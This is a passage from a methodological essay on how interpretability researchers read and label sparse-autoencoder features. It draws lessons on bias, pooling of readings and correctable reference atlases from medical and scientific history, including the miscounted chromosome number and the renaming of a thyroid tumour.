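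Money can influence readings too. People who sue over asbestos need evidence of lung damage, so their lawyers hire certified B Readers to examine their chest X-rays. In 2004, Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins had six independent physicians reread 492 X-rays from such lawsuits. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004), the original readers had reported possible asbestos damage on 95.9% of the X-rays, while the independent physicians found abnormalities on 4.5%. Gitlin's team thought the gap was too large to be ordinary disagreement between readers.

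Part of the gap comes from how the lawyers selected the X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony* quotes the team's explanation that the lawyers chose the first reader, then used the X-ray in a lawsuit because of that reader's conclusion. Nearly every X-ray in such a collection will have a positive first reading, however careful the reader was. In an extreme case, nobody has lung damage and every reader mistakenly reports it on a random 4.5% of X-rays. If the lawyers keep only the X-rays that the first reader called positive, a second reader will confirm just 4.5% of them. Real mistakes are less random, because an X-ray that looks doubtful to one reader often looks doubtful to the next. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

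The lawyers could also select readers. According to AuntMinnie's *Part I*, an account of the study's background, the lawyer David Setter noticed that claimants' lawyers kept using the same B Readers. A lawyer who always returns to the reader who says yes most often will get biased readings, even if that reader is sincere. Setter had an interest in the matter, since he defended companies against asbestos claims and helped start the study.

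An AI company would be in the same position as the claimants' lawyers if it chose who read its model's features and which readings to publish. Someone without a stake in the result should assign the readers, and the company should publish every reading.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Interpretability has no experiment on automation bias as direct as the mammography study. The closest is *DECODE*, which observed three experts using a new tool for checking machine-written labels. The experts had to sort all 16,384 features of one SAE into five categories. For each feature, the tool displayed activating examples from four levels of activity, labels from three language models, the phrases those labels shared, and automated scores.

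Each expert read about a hundred features by hand in about two hours, and a classifier trained on those readings sorted the rest. The table gives the final number of features in each category and, in brackets, the number the expert placed there by hand.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
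| Label misses a pattern in the wording | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Label misses the topic or context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| One concept split arbitrarily in two | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

The experts agreed that most of the failures came from features with no coherent pattern rather than from bad labels, but they disagreed on the rarer failures. From Expert 1's three examples of missed wording, a classifier assigned 70 features to that category, while from Expert 2's six it assigned 1,187. A classifier can't learn a category reliably from so few examples, and it applies any quirk in them thousands of times.

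No two experts sorted more than 25 of the same features by hand. If Kim and colleagues calculated the experts' kappas (0.481 to 0.663) from those features, the estimates are very rough.

Experts were meant to look at the examples before the machine's phrases, but the tool didn't force them to, and Expert 2 read the phrases first. For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing", so Expert 2 searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. A closer look later revealed paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and Expert 2 reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features. This is anchoring, though in an unexpected direction, because the machine's wording led the expert to search too literally and reject a good label.

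Experts 1 and 3 formed their own ideas first, and Kim and colleagues did not see this bias in them. But Expert 1 also used the machine's phrases when stuck. After finding no pattern in feature 582, Expert 1 took "careful examination of records" from those phrases, then went back to the examples and found several that didn't fit. The suggestion did no harm here because the expert tested it. With only three people, the study can't separate the effect of reading order from differences between the experts. When the experts compared pairs of features, the tool showed all of them a machine label above the examples, so none of those readings was fully independent.

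Kim and colleagues also tested whether pooling the experts' work improved it. They measured quality with macro-F1, which combines two kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of the features placed in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the features belonging there that the expert found. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 11 features belong in a category, and an expert puts 10 features there, of which 5 are correct. Precision is 5/10, recall is 5/11 and F1 is 0.48. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the five categories, so a category with 11 features counts as much as one with 100.

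| Whose labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |
| One expert, counting only features read by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |

The last row suggests that group judgment contributed little to the rise from about 0.4 to 0.62. Three experts together did about as well as one expert did on the features that expert had read. Pooling helped mainly by replacing the classifier's guesses with hand readings, for a net gain of 158 correct labels over the three experts' sessions. Voting added a net gain of nine. It had little chance to add more, since only 33 features had hand readings from two or more experts.

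The test also favoured the group because it covered only the 233 features that at least one expert had read by hand. The pooled labels for the other 16,151 features included no hand readings, and the 0.62 does not measure the accuracy of those labels.

The answer key isn't fully independent either, because its author consulted a language model's reasons before settling on each final answer. If those reasons anchored the author, the key contains the bias that the study warns about.

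### Ways of combining readings

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, they discuss the case or a third reader decides (arbitration). The US programme for coal miners records a final finding of dust disease only after at least two readers agree under a fixed procedure (Attfield and Petsonk, 2004).

The table shows how well independent readers like Ben, the invented reader from the thresholds discussion, would do under different rules if one label in ten were bad.

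| Rule | Bad labels flagged | Good labels flagged | d′ | Readings per 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 16% | 1.5 | 100 |
| Flag if either of two readers does | 91% | 29% | 1.9 | 200 |
| Flag only if both readers do | 49% | 3% | 1.9 | 200 |
| A third reader decides disagreements | 78% | 7% | 2.3 | 228 |

Arbitration gives the same answers as a majority of three but takes 228 readings instead of 300, because the third vote only matters when the first two differ. For a safety check, it may be better to flag a label if either reader flags it.

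These figures depend on the third reader not seeing the first two readings. A third reader who knows that a senior colleague said yes may simply side with that colleague.

In a discussion, unlike a vote, one reader can point out evidence the others missed. Three readers might vote two to one for "expired documents" until the dissenter shows the others the yoghurt sentence. But people also change their minds to be polite or to finish the meeting. The panel in Elmore and colleagues' biopsy study sensibly had each member read every case alone before the group met. Readers could also write down which piece of evidence changed their mind. If they can't name any, they may be deferring to someone.

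When there are many untrained raters, a formula can combine their answers in place of a meeting. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked whether labels for neurons in vision networks predict activity on all images, not just those that activate the neuron most strongly. They paid people online to mark which images contained, say, a lizard, then calculated how closely the answers tracked the neuron's activity. Having three people mark every image in the collection would have cost about $600 per label.

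The team first saved money by choosing images carefully. A small random sample would probably contain no lizards, so they favoured images on which the neuron was unusually active and which SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, rated as likely to show a lizard. To avoid distorting the result, they gave each image less weight the more they had raised its chance of selection.

The second saving came from how they combined the answers. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard. One rater will correctly mark about 9 of the 10 but also wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990, so a single yes is right only about 6% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a lizard is really there:

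odds = starting odds × (0.87 / 0.13)^(yes answers − no answers).

If the starting probability is 1%, two yes answers and no noes raise it to 31%, and three raise it to 75%. A simple majority vote would treat two yes answers as certain.

When the team used the same 1% starting probability for every image, the formula did about as well as majority voting. The saving came from using SigLIP's estimate for each image instead. In the final version of the work, *Beyond Top Activations*, choosing images carefully cuts the number needed about 13-fold, and the improved method of combining ratings cuts the ratings needed per image about threefold. Together, they make the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The 2025 version reported larger savings, about 30-fold and fivefold respectively.

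The raters never see SigLIP's estimate, so it can't anchor them, but it can still bias the result. The labelling method that ranked first in the 2025 comparison had used SigLIP to write its labels. It ranked first with either kind of starting probability, but on one network its lead in correlation over the next method grew from 0.028 to 0.052 when the team used SigLIP's estimates.

The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If everyone mistakes salamanders for lizards, three yes answers are barely better than one. Crowd rating suits questions like "is there a lizard in this picture?", which most people can answer. It would be much less suitable for naming a feature, because there may be no single answer for the raters' errors to vary around.

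### Two accounts of the same networks

Teams of researchers can disagree just as individual readers do. One dispute concerned small networks that learn to combine permutations, ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and has to name the one permutation that has the same effect as doing both in order. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a later study of the same task, points out that the test only puts familiar permutations into new pairs, so the network can pass only by learning the rule. The networks are tiny and mathematicians understand the task thoroughly, so researchers should find it easy to agree on this case.

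Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks store each permutation as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiply the matrices and read off the answer. This works because multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for the combined permutation. In the network they studied most closely, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its outputs. When they kept only that part of the outputs, the network's test error fell by 70%.

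Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and reached a different conclusion. They examined single neurons and found that nearly all of them sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5. One such neuron adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second, and the two sum to zero exactly when the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. So when the neuron is active, object 1 is not in place 5. Such facts about all 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify any permutation.

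Stander and colleagues thought two of the earlier team's four lines of evidence fitted their own account equally well. They could not reproduce the other two, the stored grids and the multiplication, except in one very simple case. They then tested their account by altering 128 networks. For example, it implies that reversing the sign of one permutation's numbers should ruin the cancellation, but reversing both should not. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed one and stayed at 100% when they reversed both.

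*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described the neurons correctly, and that every network examined had both patterns. But both teams had missed how the neurons work together. The grids shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors (lists of numbers), and each neuron handles one pair of them. This also appears to explain an old puzzle about why networks learn one family of grids much more often than another of the same size. The first family needs only 5 vectors, and so 5² = 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

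Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by testing whether each could guarantee a network's accuracy faster than trying every input. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealized network, then calculates how far the real one could depart from it. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks they trained. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half, and many of those networks turned out not to follow it.

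Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these alterations was therefore weak evidence that an explanation was right, although they could have exposed a wrong one. Wu and colleagues say that in their own test, a good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is not strong evidence against it, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves further choices.

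A vote between the first two teams would have chosen one incomplete account and discarded useful observations from the other. The second team, Stander and colleagues, helped by going beyond the first team's conclusion. They noticed the same matrix patterns early on, then kept looking for what the patterns meant. The subject is still open. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) offers proofs, but for simplified training in which the network sees every pair.

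### Reviewing a result after publication

Twenty months passed between the first account of the permutation networks and the study that reconciled the competing accounts. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the dispute to argue for continuous review. They want a public site where researchers can post replications, failed replications, criticisms and unfinished results at any time. Much of this material is now in chat servers and social media threads, where newcomers can't find it and it may disappear.

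The site would also have pages where people debate proposed guidelines, such as a rule that every circuit study should run a particular test. Software would record which evidence each claim depends on and warn people following the claim if that evidence failed. Reviewers would build a public record of their work, since checking other people's results currently earns little credit.

Lan and colleagues consider the objection that formal standards could discourage unusual work. They answer that the guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and only one part of judging a study. They have not yet built the site or tested whether people would use it, which is a larger difficulty.

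The permutation dispute gives the proposal only partial support. With a website for recording disagreements, other researchers could have learned about Stander and colleagues' failed replications sooner. But the two teams were already talking, and Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions. The slow part was finding out why the accounts differed, which took new mathematics and a better test that a website would not have supplied.

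Continuous review could also make readings less independent. A researcher who opens a page with forty comments and a list of trending claims will know the popular view before looking at any evidence. Lan and colleagues suggest anonymous reviewing, which would hide reviewers' identities but leave their opinions visible. The site could instead hide the comments on a feature or circuit until a visitor has submitted their own reading.

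### A protocol for the order of evidence

Kim and colleagues recommend that tools make experts look at the evidence before they see the machines' conclusions. The protocol proposed below extends that advice. It is meant for reference cases and for features that a safety claim depends on, because it would take too long for routine labelling.

| Stage | What the reader sees | What the reader records |
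|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twenty activating examples from several levels of activity, with a different random draw for each reader | Anything odd, then a label or "no pattern", with a percentage confidence |
| 2 | Near misses, and results for sentences the reader wrote | A revised label and confidence |
| 3 | What happens when someone forces the feature up or down, after the reader has predicted it | A revised label and confidence |
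| 4 | Several machine-written labels, in random order and without scores | Any change, and the example that justified it |
| 5 | The automated scores | Any change, and the reason |
| 6 | The other readers' records | Any change, and the evidence behind it |

The software locks each entry before it opens the next stage, so readers can change their minds but can't erase what they first thought. Two readers complete the first five stages separately. If their labels differ, a third reader completes the same stages without knowing about the disagreement. The three meet only after that, with everyone's examples available to them. They can conclude with "no agreed reading", and the oddities from stage 1 stay in the record whatever they decide.

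Machine labels are worth including, though readers see them late. The label for feature 10361 was right, and a reader who has already studied the examples can test it better. To find out how easily readers defer to the labels, the organizers can replace them with wrong ones for one feature in ten. They should warn readers beforehand and reveal the wrong labels at the end so that none enters the atlas.

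A team can also test whether it matters if readers see the machine label before or after the examples. The team prepares a right and a wrong label for each of several features with planted answers, then randomly assigns which order each reader gets. If readers reject the wrong labels equally often in both orders, and are equally accurate when the label is right, the team can drop the fixed order.

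## Finding and correcting mistaken categories in an atlas

Readers who work separately and see the machine's label last have still learned what to look for from someone's reference cases. If a category in the atlas is wrong, they can all make the same mistake without influencing one another. This has happened several times in medicine and biology, for different reasons.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

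Humans have 46 chromosomes, the threads that carry genes, but biologists in the early twentieth century miscounted them in thin slices of tissue where the threads lay crowded together. An early count gave 47 in the testis and 48 in the ovary. In the 1920s the American zoologist Theophilus Painter settled on 48 for both sexes. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, he did so despite noting only 46 in his best cells, and at least 40 studies over the next 33 years reported the same number he did.

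Those 40 studies were not independent checks, because everyone who counted already knew the accepted answer. Researchers who counted 46 chromosomes in a cell could suppose that two were hidden or lost, but they had no reason to question a count of 48. According to *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*, in 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu counted 48 in all four skin cells he examined and in 91 of 124 spleen cells. He counted 46 in only 11 of the spleen cells.

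Expectation may not fully explain the error. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, blames a narrow point in one pair of chromosomes, which made it look like two pairs joined end to end. That would also produce a count of exactly 48, but it fits less well with Painter's best cells, which showed 46. Harper (2006), in *The discovery of the human chromosome number in Lund, 1955–1956*, cites both the need for technical advances and the influence of conclusions people had already accepted. Poor slides probably explain how the error began, and expectation helps explain why it lasted.

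Joe Hin Tjio, working in Albert Levan's laboratory in Sweden, found 46 chromosomes in lung cells from human embryos. He counted them in more than 250 cells, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. In *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), Tjio and Levan describe pressing some cells flat with a needle while watching through the microscope, to be sure that no chromosome escaped. This ruled out lost chromosomes, the usual explanation for a low count. They also thought one of Hsu's published photographs fitted 46 better than 48. They reported that another Swedish group had repeatedly counted 46 in liver cells but had put the study aside because it could not find all 48.

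Better slides alone were not enough to correct the human chromosome count. Hsu had accidentally discovered a treatment that spreads chromosomes apart, but he still published the incorrect count of 48. A blind test might have exposed the error earlier, if someone had mixed photographs of human cells with photographs from other species and asked for counts without naming the species.

### A gland and a hand

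The thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, is large in healthy infants and shrinks during long illness. Anatomists learned its normal size largely from the bodies of poor people, many of whom had died after long illnesses. When a seemingly healthy baby died suddenly, pathologists would find a thymus far larger than this "normal" size and blame it for the death. Radiologists saw the same thing in living babies, as a wide shadow on a chest X-ray. From the early twentieth century into the 1950s, doctors irradiated many infants to shrink healthy thymuses.

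Two doctors could agree exactly on the size of a thymus and both be wrong to call it enlarged, because they shared a mistaken standard of normal size. They should have compared it with the thymuses of healthy people who had died suddenly, for example in accidents. Irradiation also seemed to work, because the shadow of the thymus shrank and the babies usually lived, but they would have lived anyway. A British inquiry reported in 1931 that it had found no evidence for the supposed disease, but irradiation continued until researchers linked it to thyroid cancer around 1950.

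Interpretability researchers could similarly acquire a false idea of what a normal feature looks like. Someone who has mainly seen the features that laboratories choose to publish may mistake an ordinary, untidy feature for a failure. The researcher can check this much more easily than the anatomist could, because a random sample of features from the same SAE is very easy to draw.

The bone-age atlas of William Greulich and Idell Pyle has a different weakness, which is that its standard plates come from a study of well-off white children in Cleveland, Ohio, in the 1930s and early 1940s. A doctor compares an X-ray of a child's left hand with the plates, and the closest one gives the child's "bone age". If that is far behind the child's real age, the doctor may suspect a growth disorder. But later studies found that healthy children from some other populations have bone ages that are, on average,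 ahead of or behind their real ages at certain stages of childhood.

Readers can agree on the right plate for a child without discovering that the age printed under it is wrong for that child's population. X-rays of healthy local children of known age would reveal the error. Doctors still use the atlas because it is quick and familiar. If the plates run eight months ahead for a particular child, they will probably run about eight months ahead at the next visit too, so the doctor can still see how fast the bones are maturing. But the same error could harm a young migrant without papers whose legal age depends on the X-ray.

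A feature label also applies to a specific population, which is one model, one SAE and one collection of text. In the BERT study, the same neuron seemed to respond to different things in different collections. An atlas entry should therefore name the texts used to check its label.

### What training hides

The microbiologist Ludwik Fleck gave a general account of such errors in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935). He argued that a beginner at the microscope sees a confusion of shapes. Training in a research community, with its own methods and expectations, teaches the beginner to recognize forms at once, but also makes the beginner less able to see whatever contradicts those forms.

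In Fleck's own field, for example, early bacteriologists believed that each species of bacterium had a fixed form. Because of this belief, they transferred their cultures to fresh dishes every day and paid little attention to very young or very old ones, so they missed the changes that would have shown them how much bacteria vary. A website that shows only a feature's strongest examples could similarly hide contrary evidence from people who believe that each feature has one meaning.

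Shared categories also help researchers notice mistakes. Fleck himself thought an untrained observer sees very little. Tjio could contradict the textbooks because biologists already agreed on what a chromosome was and had settled on a number. If every laboratory had used its own definition, 46 would have been one more result among many. The same applies to feature 4017, the invented feature for things past a time limit. A reader can point to its activation on expired yoghurt to show that the label "expired documents" is wrong, but only because somebody wrote down a label definite enough to test. An atlas therefore needs definite categories and a way to collect the cases that don't fit them.

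### How pathologists renamed a thyroid cancer

In 2016 an international panel took the word "carcinoma" out of the name of a common thyroid tumour. The tumour became "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. (A neoplasm is an abnormal growth, which may or may not be cancer.)

The earlier category rested on little evidence. Papillary thyroid cancer is named after finger-like growths called papillae. Some tumours have no papillae and consist of small round follicles, but their cell nuclei look like those of papillary cancer. Wu and Hou (2025) recount in *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)* that two pathologists studied six such tumours in 1977 and concluded that they behaved like ordinary papillary cancer. From then on, pathologists relied mainly on the nuclei for diagnosis, even when the tumour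 was enclosed in a capsule and showed no invasion. By the 2010s, the encapsulated type made up 10% to 20% of thyroid cancers diagnosed in Europe and North America, and most patients received the same treatment as those with other papillary cancers.

*Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues, 2016) describes how the panel tested the category. The panel included 24 pathologists from seven countries, along with other specialists, a psychiatrist and a thyroid cancer survivor. The pathologists separately read digital slides of 268 tumours. At least half of them gave the expected diagnosis for only 105 of the 138 tumours submitted as noninvasive. Over eight weekly conference calls, the panel agreed on criteria and reviewed the most disputed cases. It then removed 28 of the noninvasive cases, for example because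 the nuclei were not abnormal enough or someone had found invasion. One more was a duplicate, which left 109.

The pathologists did not learn what had happened to the patients until they met in Boston in March 2015.

| | Noninvasive tumours | Invasive tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 109 | 101 |
| Median follow-up | 13 years | 3.5 years |
| Had only part of the thyroid removed | 67 | 15 |
| Had radioactive iodine treatment | 0 | at least 85 |
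| Recurrence, spread or other adverse event | 0 | 12 |
| Died of the disease | 0 | 2 |

Because the panel had fixed its criteria and its list of cases first, nobody could quietly drop a patient who had done badly. This is the part of the design most worth copying. Still, if the true risk were nearly 3%, a group of 109 would have no adverse events about one time in twenty. Nikiforov and colleagues strengthened the case with earlier reports, in which 2 of 352 such tumours had come back, both doubtful examples. The panel had also admitted only noninvasive cases without radioactive iodine treatment. This let it see how patients did without the treatment, but may have left out patients whose doctors had some reason to worry.

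Titus (2016), in an account for pathologists, reports that participants agreed on the name only half an hour before the meeting had to end. The surgeon Gerard Doherty called the change "a tempest in a teapot", because surgeons had for decades been able to treat these tumours by removing part of the thyroid. But according to the pathologist Thomas Giordano, it made an immediate difference to a patient who could now decline a larger operation.

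The panel also wrote a simple score for the nuclei, with one point each for size and shape, irregular outlines, and the texture of the contents. Two or three points count towards NIFTP. On 26 new cases, checked against genetic results, pathologists using the score were correct in 98.6% of readings of NIFTP cases and 90.1% of readings of benign ones. However, they were scoring still images, and in ordinary work they must first find the right part of the slide.

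Specialists soon began to misreport these results, including several who had sat on the original panel. Alves, Kakudo and colleagues (2018), in *Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary-Like Nuclear Features (NIFTP)*, who include those panel members, present the 98.6% and 90.1% as measures of how well the criteria separate noninvasive from invasive tumours, which the score was never meant to do. Wu and Hou write that the 109 patients had only part of the thyroid removed, although 42 had all of it removed. Neither error changes the case for the new name, but both show how easily mistakes enter the literature that later readers rely on.

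The criteria were revised twice. The 2016 rules allowed papillae in less than 1% of the tumour. Then some groups reported that tumours apparently meeting the criteria had spread. In a Canadian series, 5 of 102 patients had cancer in the lymph nodes and one had it elsewhere in the body. In another series, 3 of 105 tumours had spread to the lymph nodes, and ten carried a mutation typical of ordinary papillary cancer. Excluding tumours with any papillae removed all ten tumours with the mutation, but two patients with lymph node spread remained.

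Members of the panel therefore tightened the rule in 2018 to no well-formed papillae at all. Andrade de Almeida, Canão and colleagues (2025) report in *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment* that several studies then found no spread in tumours with up to 1% papillae, and that the World Health Organization restored the original 1% limit in 2022. Because the limit changed twice in six years, doctors comparing studies from this period need to know which version each one used.

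Hospitals also had to decide whether to revise old diagnoses. The pathologist Virginia LiVolsi, a panel member, refused to revise a case from 2012, because pathologists then did not routinely examine the whole capsule and might have missed a spot of invasion. Nikiforov stressed that the criteria had changed and that the earlier diagnoses were not errors. According to Titus, his hospital reviewed old cases only on request, and added the new reading to the record without replacing the old one.

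The old terms survived in many records. Dobrinja, Mastronardi and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Differentiated Thyroid Carcinoma in Non-Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm*, studied 1,185 patients who had surgery between 2017 and 2023. A second pathologist, who did not know the original diagnosis, had classified each tumour as NIFTP. For 491 patients (41%), the stored report used the original terms instead of NIFTP, most often the old name containing "carcinoma". The team wanted to search the reports for separate cancers that the hospitals had failed to record, but could do so only where the report named NIFTP, because otherwise they could not tell which tumour the words referred to.

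Features have no equivalent of 13 years of patient follow-up, but a team could still follow the same order of events. Someone would run steering experiments on a set of features and keep the results sealed until the readers had fixed their criteria and sorted the features. If features in two categories had the same effects on the model, the readers would have some reason to doubt the distinction. This evidence would be weaker than the patients' outcomes, because steering results vary with the strength of the intervention, while a patient's survival doesn't depend on how the pathologist set up the test.

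### Features that change with the random seed

An atlas of SAE features has a more basic problem than the thyroid panel had. Everyone on the panel could look at the same tumour, but training a second SAE may not produce the same features.

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across seeds. They saw similar instability in three language models and several SAE designs. An older design was more stable than TopK, a newer one that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active. They recommend treating a set of features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not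 as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

Changing the size of the SAE also changes the units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. By combining SAEs of different sizes, they showed that the lists are incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and many features broke down into parts that resembled the features of a smaller SAE. As an invented example, a feature for "things past a time limit" might break down into "time limits" and "already happened". A reader could label that feature correctly and still be wrong to call it a basic unit of the model.

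These results don't mean that features are arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the model's activity and preserving its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and tended to respond to rare surface details, such as particular words. As a group, though, they often reflected something that recurred across runs.

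A map shows how this is possible. A walker who goes three miles north and one mile east ends up at the same place as one who goes 2.83 miles north-east and 1.41 miles north-west. Both pairs of directions cover the same flat ground, and neither is the true pair. Likewise, two SAEs may find the same small region, or subspace, of the model's activity but divide it along different directions. One SAE's reader would label "north" and the other's "north-east", and they could argue about which feature is real even though both SAEs found the same region.

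This makes the low figure of 30% less alarming for an atlas than it looks, as long as the editors favour features that recur. It also suggests that some entries should describe a group of related features instead of assigning a meaning to each one.

### Coffee, coffins and missing words

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes misleading labels in a public collection of features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt examined features of Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia, where a language model had written the labels. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", so it also responded to "coffin". When they suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a "coffin". A feature labelled as being about Morocco responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

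Another feature, labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to "coffee" alone, but did respond to "cup of coffee" and "cup of poison". A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

They also found that the labels did little to distinguish similar features. Five features in one layer had labels about coffee. For each, they chose ten words or phrases that should suit its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for "cafés and coffee culture". Only two of the five sets got the strongest response from the intended feature, after adjusting for how active each feature usually is. Three features in different layers had exactly the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects when steered.

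Ronge and colleagues selected these examples from one model and one family of SAEs, and they say they lacked the resources for a representative survey, so the examples don't show how common bad labels are. They also found features that behaved as their labels suggested. A feature for grief and regret made the model write sad continuations of cheerful sentences, and one for lists made it write lists.

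The coffin example is also better evidence against the label than against the feature. Ronge and colleagues argue that a feature for a string of letters undermines the hope of finding human concepts inside the model. But "coff" describes the feature's activity and its effect on the output equally well. A reader who tested the feature on the word "coffin" would have quickly corrected the label. The drinks feature is harder to relabel, because no ordinary phrase covers "what comes after 'cup of' or 'drink'".

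Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for such cases. They argue that a good new word is general enough to use in many contexts but precise enough to be informative. To demonstrate this, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied. Both words expressed human ideas to the model, whereas an atlas mostly needs words that explain the model's concepts to readers, which may be much harder.

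The thyroid panel faced a similar choice. It considered existing terms such as "follicular adenoma", a benign tumour, but chose a new name describing what pathologists could see. The name is clumsy, but it doesn't carry the associations of "cancer". For the drinks feature, a clumsy description would also be safer than "coffee", which could lead people to assume they already know what the feature does.

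### Has interpretability locked in any errors?

Nothing in interpretability is comparable to the 40 studies that confirmed 48 chromosomes. The coffee label in a widely used public reference was wrong, but Ronge and colleagues don't show that anyone had drawn a false conclusion from it before they checked it.

The best-documented reuse of a doubtful label involves the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M. Haklay and colleagues took the label from a published analysis and used it in their answer key for testing an AI agent. This was one step of lock-in, because the label became the standard for judging new readings. The researchers caught the problem themselves because they investigated the agent's disagreements with the key instead of counting them all as mistakes.

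Language models write most feature labels and may have read earlier ones during training, so they could reuse a familiar name for new features without fresh evidence. In one study, Claude could recite a famous circuit from memory. The risk is plausible, but nobody has shown that such memories distort the labels of new features.

The rapid turnover of models offers some protection against mistaken categories, since people will forget a bad label for a single feature when they stop using its SAE. Broader assumptions, such as the idea that each feature should have one short name, could last much longer because researchers carry them from one model to the next.

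### Keeping an atlas correctable

The following rules are suggestions for an atlas of about a hundred reference features, and nobody has tested them together.

The atlas should have an "unexplained" category, and its editors should expect to use it often. In Kim and colleagues' study, nearly half of one SAE's features ended up in the category for examples with no coherent pattern. A category that large may contain several kinds of feature that nobody has recognized yet. At each yearly review, readers could take 20 unexplained features at random and look for anything they share. They should record what they tried so that the next group doesn't repeat it.

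Editors should also record dissent, with the evidence for it. The Swedish group that kept counting 46 chromosomes treated an important observation as a failure. An entry might read "four readers say typing errors, one says rare words", followed by the sentence that led the fifth reader to disagree. If readers raise the same objection to three entries, the category itself may be mistaken.

Each label needs a version number and a date, and the old wording should stay visible. Someone reading a 2026 paper can then find out what "the coffee feature" meant at the time. The record for the feature that responded to coffins might look like this:

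| Version | Label | Evidence | Checked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | References to coffee | Activating texts, read by a language model | Web text |
| 2 | The letters "coff", as in "coffee" and "coffin" | Active on "coffin"; forcing it down replaces "coffin" with "casket" | A few written test sentences |

The version number should cover the criteria as well as the label. The same thyroid tumour with a few papillae could be classified as NIFTP in 2017, something else in 2019 and NIFTP again in 2023, because the criteria changed. The editors should also keep a list of the papers and tools that use each entry, and tell the people responsible for them when the entry changes.

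Once a year, readers should relabel some old cases without seeing the existing labels. Re-examination can change many labels. In *Validating the 2022 WHO classification in thyroid carcinomas*, pathologists reviewed tumours first classified under the 2004 rules, and 28 (11%) no longer counted as cancer. For features, the editors could mix 30 old cases with 30 new ones. If the readers agree with one another on the old cases but not with the atlas, the old labels are probably wrong. If they disagree with one another more on the old cases than on the new ones, the category may be unclear.

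Hiding the label won't help if all the readers learned from the same atlas. Many biologists could have recounted the chromosomes on Painter's slides without seeing his figures and still have looked for 48, because they had all been taught that number. At least one reader in each round should have never used the atlas, and the set of directions they label should include random ones, which have no established meaning to find.

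Editors can test stability by training four more SAEs with new seeds and looking for a close match to each reference feature. They might keep a feature as an individual entry only if it has a match in at least three of the four. Under that rule, a feature with a 90% chance of reappearing in any one run would pass about 95% of the time, and a feature with a 30% chance would pass about 8% of the time. Features that fail may still be useful, so the editors should check whether a group of them covers the same region in each SAE and, if so, describe the group in one entry. They should also repeat the test with a different collection of text, since new seeds can't reveal a bias that comes from the data.

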